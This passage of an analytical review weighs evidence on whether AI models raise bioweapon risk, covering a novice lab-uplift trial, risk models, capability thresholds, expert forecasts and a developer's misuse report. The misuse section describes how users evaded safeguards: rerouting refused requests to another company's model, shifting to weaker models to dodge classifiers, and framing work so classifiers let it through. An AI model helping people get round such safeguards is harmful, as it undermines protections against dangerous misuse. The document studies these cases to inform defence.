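People with AI models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, but it just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of those with models succeeding against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the people who kept attending may have differed between the two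 groups, and because the organisers made several comparisons without correcting for their number.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That ratio would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%, though anything from 4.5% to 15.5% is plausible. The organisers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it should count for less than the measure they registered.

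The researchers also divided the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people got past the step with models than with only the internet. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through. It does suggest that models helped people get started. A beginner with only the internet may spend days finding out what kind of method to use.

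The way participants used the models partly fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. Forty per cent of participants with models never uploaded a picture, although doing so might have given them some of the same help. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have made a difference.

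But the results did not follow how much manual skill each task required. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells unaided, though many biologists would say this depends on careful cleanliness and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. The worst result for models was in assembling DNA, part of which is done on a computer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task.

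### Hands or bad advice

Nine months after the trial's results appeared, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked closely at the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. A good model should be able to help with these choices because they require no manual skill.

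Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 60 went on to succeed, so at first sight most people had made the right choice and then failed at the bench. Their success rate there would be

12/56 ≈ 21%

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last recorded attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose experiment could have worked, and their success rate was

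12/29 ≈ 41%

By this count, more people failed because they chose a wrong design (31) than because of a problem at the bench (17). The models had often given incorrect advice about the design. This matters for forecasts because a better model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can improve someone's bench skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and that these models handle badly written questions better. The team expects that a new trial could find more uplift.

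The paper says only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". People who chose the right design may have been more able or more careful in general, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with that design. Classifying people by their last attempt also pushes the figure up. Someone who began with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a design failure, although their bench work failed first. If none of the 31 people who chose the wrong design could have succeeded with the right one, the rate for all 60 would be 20%. The 41% is an upper bound if people who chose wrongly were no better at the bench than those who chose correctly, which seems a safe enough assumption.

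The reanalysis covers only the people who had models, so it can't show how much the bad advice hurt their results. Participants with only the internet had to make the same choice, and 18% of them completed the task. They may have chosen wrongly just as often as the people with models. Applying the same method to their notebooks would show whether the models led people into mistakes or merely failed to prevent them. Even after this correction, 17 of the 29 people with a workable design did not get a working result because they lacked bench skill.

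### The dispute over tacit knowledge

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the older argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from using a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, and instead rank skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision (weeks without it), weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably and recognise common faults, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

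Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter a genetic engineering competition every year.

Those students have teachers, so they are a poorer guide to someone working alone in secret than Active Site's participants are. Without AI models or supervision, 78% of the internet group met the standard for handling small volumes within eight weeks and 55% kept cells growing, roughly as Jia and colleagues would predict. Fewer than 20% succeeded at each of the harder tasks. Outsiders have little way to check whether the simplest route really avoids those harder skills, since a detailed public defence of the claim would have to describe the route.

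Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has a different complaint, that assessments of this kind concentrate on the earliest stage of weapon development and leave out the processing, scaling up, testing and delivery that follow, each of which needs its own expertise. Both laboratory trials fit this description. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, and its participants did not have to obtain materials secretly, set up equipment or join the stages together. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that anyone who passed could run a whole project. The trials test individuals' tacit knowledge but barely test the tacit knowledge held by teams and organisations.

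A low success rate in Active Site's laboratory therefore supports her view less than it might seem to, and a high rate would not have refuted it. Her historical cases are also limited as evidence, because Soviet factories were trying to produce weapons in quantity and to a military standard, which an attacker relying on contagion might not need to do.

The two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Both say that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it and how much a more accurate model could make up for its absence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that even flawless instructions would leave a novice without the skill to carry them out or adapt them. The closest test of this claim is the group of 29 people who had a workable design. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, after at most eight weeks in a laboratory and with no human teacher.

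### Whether novices are the right people to test

Both trials have also been criticised for recruiting novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a model could become dangerous in the hands of trained people well before novices in a trial showed any benefit, and a company that waited for novices to succeed would be warned late. The anthrax letters of 2001 lend some support to this concern, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

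The main reason to study novices is that far more people lack laboratory training than have it, so even a small chance of success for each could add up to a larger total risk. Novices are also easier to study. An organiser can find 150 people who all know next to nothing, while differences in speciality and experience among 150 virologists would make any uplift harder to detect.

In Active Site's trial, the organisers found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of models on participants' success at growing cells (P = 0.27). But nearly all the participants had very little experience, so the result is only weak evidence about graduate students or working scientists.

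There is little evidence from professionals, and none of it comes from controlled trials. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Models also seem weak at deciding what to try next, which a trained team would want help with. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects and asked them for the next experiment, and the best agent met about two in five of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they had failed to apply, so an experienced scientist who supplied such hints might get much more help from them.

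### Trials that take longer than the models last

The models in Active Site's trial were already becoming outdated when the results came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 with two weeks of the trial left, and the organisers added it. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the analysis of what had gone wrong with the DNA task followed in November.

A researcher who helped run the trial wrote an essay on its lessons for METR, which evaluates AI models. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four leading models came out while this trial was under way. The researcher therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any one release, and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each model in between.

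This would suit models that a company keeps on its own servers. If a trial reveals a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. It would not suit open-weight models, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The trial cost $1.9 million. SecureBio has argued for benchmarks partly because laboratory trials cost far more, but METR's figures suggest a smaller gap. By those figures, the virology test VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. A benchmark also loses much of its value once models beat the experts on it. The researcher considers staff a greater obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and few others know how to run one.

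Repeating the trial should be easier. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. A new trial could give one group 2025 models and another 2026 models, which would separate progress in the models from any change in how well people use them. But each extra group would need enough members, or the trial would again have too few successes. The METR essay gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a worrying result. A trial with about 80 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size from a baseline of 6.6%.

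No such trial of 2026 models, and no controlled laboratory trial with trained biologists, seems to have appeared by early December. The September review still took its evidence about laboratory work from Active Site's trial of 153 novices. Active Site has said it wants to repeat the trial and extend it to other skill levels, such as PhD students. The METR researcher thinks studies of expert teams will be much harder to design, because experts are scarce and success at something new is difficult to define. The researcher wants pilots to begin now and, in the same essay, advises companies to have safeguards working before any trial shows they are needed, since safeguards also take months to build.

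## Risk models, expert forecasts and capability thresholds

A trial can estimate how many more beginners complete a laboratory task when they have an AI model. Before releasing that model, its developer needs to know how much more likely it makes an attack, which also depends on how many people would try, what else they would have to get right, and whether anyone would stop them. No experiment can measure all of that, so biosecurity analysts use explicit risk models and expert judgement. AI companies have adopted both methods to decide when an AI model needs stronger safeguards.

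### Ranking dangers without numbers

In 2016 the US Department of Defense asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) might change the threats it faced. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), the resulting report, assessed each possible misuse on four factors and ranked the misuses against one another. The factors were how usable the technology was, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well defenders could prevent or limit the harm. Re-creating known viruses ranked near the top because many people already had access to the knowledge and technology, while creating entirely new pathogens ranked near the bottom because they were so hard to design. The report also listed the bottlenecks that held attackers back and the scientific developments that might remove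 them, so that officials would know what to watch.

DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) applied the framework to newer science in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*. Researchers had learned a lot about the microbes that live in the human body, which removed several of the bottlenecks listed in 2018. But another barrier remained, because treatments based on those microbes last two weeks at best and need high, repeated doses, which would make them a poor weapon. DiEuliis and colleagues thought the framework probably still worked for conventional biological agents, but less well for technologies unrelated to them.

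A defence department can use a ranking of misuses by level of concern to decide where to spend money. The ranking is less useful to an AI company with a model's score on a virology test, because nobody can say how many extra points would move a misuse from "moderate" to "high" concern.

### Chains of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, took a more mathematical approach. They treated an attack as a chain of independent steps, running from an idea to the release of a live agent. An attacker's chance at each step depends on their "power", and it follows an S-shaped curve, so that it stays low for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near certainty. Very powerful attackers are rare and weak ones common. If N similar people try, then

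expected successes = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting through one step.

Suppose that a novice has a 30% chance of succeeding at each step and an expert 80%, and that novices outnumber experts a hundred to one. In a chain of eight steps, an expert is about 2,600 times as likely as a novice to finish (0.8⁸ ÷ 0.3⁸), so a successful attack would probably come from an expert. In a chain of two steps, an expert is only about seven times as likely to finish, so the attacker would probably be a novice. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, powerful attackers dominate long chains, and weaker ones quickly overtake them as the chain gets shorter.

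They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. If an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 1% chance of completing a fourth, the chance of completing all four is 0.73%. A tool that made the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 1%, while one that doubled the chance at the hard step would raise it to almost 1.5%. A model's high score on a virology test therefore matters a good deal if acquiring knowledge is the hardest step, but very little if bench work or avoiding the police is harder.

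The assumption of independence fits AI less well than most tools. A chatbot may help a little with every step, whereas a better microscope helps with only one, and small gains multiply across steps. Raising the novice's chance from 30% to 40% at each of eight steps makes success about ten times as likely. Raising the expert's chance from 80% to 87% at each step makes success about twice as likely.

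Multipliers of that size can change who the main threat is. Take a thousand novices with a 0.01% chance each and ten experts with a 2% chance each:

novices: 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 expected successes

experts: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 expected successes

Without a model, the experts are the larger danger, with 0.2 expected successes compared with 0.1 for the novices. If a model multiplies the novices' chance of success by ten and the experts' by two, the novices account for 1.0 expected successes and the experts for 0.4. The novices then become the larger danger and the total rises from 0.3 to 1.4, although a novice with the model still fails 999 times in 1,000.

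All of these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get by experiment. If 77 novices attempted the whole chain with such a model, the most likely number of successes would be zero, the same as without it. Researchers can only measure performance on easier tasks and use it to infer the chance of completing the whole chain.

### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt at that inference. Righetti considered individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, a type of attacker that some specialists think gets too much attention. He identified three technical barriers: finding a suitable virus, making it, and planning and carrying out an attack without getting caught.

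For the last two, he proposed capability thresholds that a trial could test. A model would cross them if it enabled an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus and also helped people write attack plans that an expert panel, like the one in RAND's trial, judged satisfactory.

He then estimated six quantities: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share whom defences would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack became an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Multiplying his central estimates for three of these gives the yearly number of attempts by people able to make a virus, before anyone stops them:

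| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus, before → after | Would try, per million able, before → after | Capable attempts a year, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

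The order reverses here too. Biologists with PhDs account for about half of the capable attempts before the thresholds are crossed and about a tenth afterwards. Capable attempts by graduates rise 22-fold, with a factor of 11 coming from the assumed increase in skill and a factor of two from the assumption that more of them would try. A laboratory trial could test the assumption about skill, but no trial can measure how many people would decide to attack.

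Righetti combined all six quantities in a simulation and estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion, the level that OpenAI's framework treats as severe harm. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

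The 90% range for his starting figure runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, while the estimated effect of AI is a sevenfold rise. That rise may be more reliable than the probability before or after it, because an error in the chance that an outbreak spreads, for example, would change both by the same factor. But weighing the danger against a model's benefits requires the probabilities themselves, which are largely informed guesses.

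### Where to draw the line

Researchers disagree about which harms and which people a threshold should cover. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that asking whether a tool helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and leaves out accidents. They proposed testing for abilities that substantially simplify, speed up or enable work that could cause a pandemic or a similar disaster among animals or plants, whether or not the user intends harm.

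They were especially concerned with biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. For each of the National Academies' bottlenecks, they listed the kind of AI that might ease it. A chatbot that helps with troubleshooting or a model that directs robots might ease the laboratory steps in re-creating a known virus. A model trained on genomes might make it easier to alter a virus's complex traits or design a new virus. In 2024 they knew of no published outside assessment of any such model's biosecurity risks.

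*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on chatbots and set a much lower threshold for harm, at 100 casualties. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, turned the wording of companies' safety policies into criteria for a trial. In biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not have finished a degree in the subject. Some participants wrote an attack plan with a model from the start. Others used only a search engine, and some of them then revised their plans with the model. Separating new plans from revised ones is useful because an attacker may already have a plan and need help only with its weak points.

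Experts sometimes rated plans written with the model as equivalent to expert instruction, but Amazon's study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. For biology, good instructions had not produced plans that were reliably better than the comparison group's. Amazon sells the kind of technology it was testing, but it published its criteria, so outsiders can reuse them.

The choice of participants could decide such a result. Righetti's biology threshold concerns people who have finished a science or engineering degree, while Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a biology degree. A model that helped only biology graduates could therefore cross Righetti's threshold but show no benefit in Gupta and colleagues' test.

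The burden of proof matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues count a gain as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a model will tend to pass if the trial is small or noisy. The same trial would not clear the model if the company had to rule out a dangerous gain. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those without finished the core tasks. Because there was no significant gain, the models would pass the first kind of test, but they would fail one that required ruling out a doubling of the success rate. By a standard approximation, the difference between the groups was between −9 and +6 percentage points. The top of that range is below Righetti's ten points, and the virus in the trial was easier to make than influenza. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's paper on the trial, lists Righetti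 as a co-author.

The US executive order of October 2023 set cruder thresholds, based on the computing power used to train a model, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, whose lead author worked at the AI company Cohere, objected that small models sometimes match large ones, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by changing the mix of training data.

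### Acting because they could not rule it out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in early 2025, required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards before releasing it with ordinary ones. If the company couldn't show this, it had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model.

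Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic began preparing them for later models. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the model outperformed earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic turned the protections on as a precaution, saying it "could not rule out the need" for them, though it had not determined that the model required them. It planned to continue testing and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

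OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier that year, it had warned that models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" (quoted by Righetti). Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model had High capability if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because the baseline stays fixed at 2021, small gains add up even as the information available online improves. The upper level, Critical, covers new and highly dangerous threats.

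Anthropic has revised its policy several times. In March 2025, according to its list of changes, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In May, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the theft standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it hopes to achieve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the unconditional commitments include at least ASL-3 protection (classifiers, access controls and security) for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Version 3.3, from May 2026, reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

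Each company therefore sets its own threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. In 2025 both used this discretion to add safeguards before they had proof that a model had reached the threshold. The arrangement does not guarantee that they will do the same when safeguards would cost them more.

### What forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

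The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the virology test VCT. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

When the experts gave the 1.5% figure, they were probably imagining an AI that good at virology in the world of the 2030s, with all the other abilities such a system would have, so the figure is not a good estimate of the risk once a real model had met the condition. Forecasts made after that point are more informative. Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader kind of disaster, which also included events causing $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different,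 but it suggests that forecasters took a high VCT score less seriously once a real model had one and nothing terrible had followed.

Forecasters in that second survey also predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial before the results were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, about twice the true figure, and 27% of the group with models, about five times the true figure. Virologists had the highest medians, 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%, though the samples were too small to establish that one group was more accurate than another.

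Respondents to one survey predicted that models would pass a written virology test years later than they actually did, while respondents to the other greatly overestimated how much models would help people in the laboratory. Both errors concern the link between what models know and what they help people do, which any estimate of risk based on test scores has to assume.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast of the success rate for novices with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are somewhat doubtful because the VCT forecast failed so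 early.

Forecasters were more hopeful about safeguards. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen orders and developers protected their models against jailbreaking. By those estimates, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. The lower estimate also assumed that leading models would be proprietary, with weights that users can't download, a condition not met as of late 2026.

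### A headline from 25 people

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials. The Axios article *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that 70% of "more than 100" experts believed AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

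The 70% figure comes from an optional section on chemical and biological weapons that only 25 people answered. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of them thought AI already raised the risk and 37% expected it to within two to three years, which adds up to about 17 people. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. At the launch event, an adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave 70%, rather than 33%, as the share who thought AI already raised the risk, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

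The same adviser said she had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. The written answers also showed more disagreement than the headline suggested. Respondents accepted that AI can help design pathogens, but some insisted that growing, storing and spreading them was still the real obstacle. They also disagreed about whether small groups or states were the main threat.

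These exercises are less independent than they seem, because Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute co-wrote the security survey and the account of the trial forecasts, and helped with the expert review of Righetti's estimates. Agreement among their answers is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had worked on each, though the overlap doesn't make the answers wrong.

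### The sceptical case, two years on

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024 before most of this evidence existed, argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust test of it, and that the literature offered neither. It found four studies of chatbots. One had no comparison group, the trials by RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to judge it. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four. A US commission on biotechnology also concluded in January 2024 that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk.

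They were equally doubtful about specialised biological models. Tools that predict protein shapes still made mistakes that limited their use in drug design, good biological data was scarce and expensive, and someone still had to make whatever a tool proposed. They recommended studying the whole process from idea to release, and paying more attention to biological models than to general chatbots. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and said dismissing it would be irresponsible.

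Part of this argument was too strong even at the time, because the paper treated the lack of a statistically significant result in RAND's trial as evidence that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Later evidence has overturned the claim about information. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to 2025 models did far better on VCT than novices with only the internet. The argument about biological tools has also weakened. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team described a synthetic virus it had designed with generative AI, the first time anyone had used the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. A skilled team made the virus in a proper laboratory, so the result is little evidence of what amateurs could do.

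The demand for evidence about the whole chain has held up much better. Active Site's trial found no clear gain in laboratory work, and no published study has linked a model's help with information to success in the later stages. Righetti's risk model covers the whole chain but relies on judgement for most of the steps. Although the sceptics can no longer say that AI models add nothing to what a search engine provides, they can still fairly say that nobody has measured how much this help raises the chance of an attack.

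### Precaution at every release

Biosecurity has always had to act on incomplete evidence, because the events it tries to prevent are rare and may be irreversible. A simple comparison supports doing the same with AI. A safeguard is worth having if

(chance the model is dangerous) × (share of harm prevented) × (harm) > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed Righetti's thresholds. Using his figure of $100 billion in harm a year, safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm would avert an expected $9 billion a year. Refused questions and delayed research would have to cost society more than that to justify leaving the safeguards off. If the harm were a hundredth as large, the figure would be $90 million and the answer much less obvious. Analysts have studied these costs less than the harms. DiEuliis and colleagues complained that most of the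 debate about biotechnology covers risks and omits benefits.

Biosecurity precautions usually apply to a single experiment or virus, which a committee can examine for months. AI companies have to decide again at every release, often with only days to test. A trial would need about 300 people per group, four times as many as Active Site's trial had, to rule out a rise of five percentage points over the 6.6% in that trial, and it would finish after the next model was out. "We cannot rule it out" will nearly always be true of any model that does well on written tests, so it soon stops distinguishing one model from another. Provisional safeguards are then likely to become permanent, whether or not the danger was real.

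Blocking some legitimate work as a precaution seems acceptable for a model that stays on a company's servers, provided the company keeps measuring how much it blocks and states what evidence would persuade it to relax. Repeated releases also raise the chance of the opposite error, which is letting a dangerous model past the tests. If each release had a 2% chance of this error, ten releases would have an 18% chance of at least one. The case for precaution is stronger for open-weight releases because the company can't undo such a mistake.

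Acting early was also relatively easy in 2025, because Anthropic had its protections ready and could still sell the model. It will be harder at the thresholds for novel weapons and for help to state programmes. A company might reach one of them without any safeguard it trusts, and the same rule would then require it to hold the model back.

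## Evidence from models in public use

Trials, question sets and forecasts depend on assumptions about who would misuse a model and how. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check some of these assumptions because it can see users' requests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of what it had found about the use of its models in biology. The people it described were working scientists, whereas the company had designed its earlier safeguards mainly with novices in mind.

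### Watching instead of testing

A company watching real use lacks a trial's comparison group, so it can't measure uplift, and it seldom learns what happened in the laboratory afterwards. But its users are pursuing their own aims, whereas participants in the MIT hackathon had to pretend to be attackers. The company can also see how someone reacts to a refusal or returns to a project over several weeks.

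This evidence also comes late, because testing can reveal a risk before a company releases a model, but monitoring starts only once people are using it. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has almost nothing to monitor.

### Five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to dating scams. Its biology section describes five cases that could have supported weapons development. In all five, people had got around the rules that bar users in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

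The first case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months. They wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and escape immunity. The application presented them as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developers had set up another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

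In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional background planned experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this work. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the applicants proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. But knowing which genes help a virus escape immunity is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

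The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules, along with software to optimise them. The researcher's stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins they were. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons.

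Anthropic wrote of the researchers that it did "not assert that they intended harm". Some coverage was less careful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models for that purpose, which goes well beyond the evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explained that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, but "blocked" is too strong for a case in which the operator returned within days. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, so it never had to decide what the research was for.

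### Scientists and novices

Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerned people with "basic STEM backgrounds". The people in the five cases were trained researchers, and several had laboratories and government funding. They had much of what Active Site's novices lacked, but a model can still save such people time. Claude might save a scientist weeks of work by drafting a grant application in an hour, though the experiments might well have gone ahead without its help.

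The cases are therefore a good reason to add trained, state-supported teams to a threat model that covers only lone novices, but not to remove the novices. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon and is refused leaves little to investigate. The links to states also partly reflect where the company looked. A scientist in a permitted country could have done the same work without breaking the regional rules, and might never have come to the investigators' attention.

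It would also be a mistake to turn the five cases into a rate. The number that a company detects depends on how good it is at detection:

cases detected = actual cases × share detected

The five cases Anthropic reported don't show how many such projects exist, because nobody knows what share of them it catches. Five detections would imply ten projects if it caught half of them, and 500 if it caught 1%. Anthropic also detected more than five, since it described these cases as only examples of what it had found. If next year's report describes ten, that could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

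The closest thing to a count comes from a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic called adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. These findings give some idea of how much legitimate work surrounds the worrying cases, but they cover only one month and one group of users.

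The cases establish that scientists with state links want American models enough to evade restrictions on them, though a single well-documented case would have established this. They don't prove that an attack is closer, and Anthropic said they were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons. Other companies hold part of the evidence on these cases. For example, when the chikungunya platform sent a refused request to a competitor's model, only the competitor could see whether that model answered. Anthropic said it shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities.

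### Why a conversation doesn't reveal its purpose

The same experiment can serve medicine, defence or weapons development. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

Asking scientists what their work is for may not help either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone in that position could describe their work honestly to a chatbot and still be contributing to a weapon.

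A classifier receives the text of a request and perhaps any attached files. It can learn to recognise a topic, such as virology, but it has no basis for distinguishing between two people who ask the same question for different reasons.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

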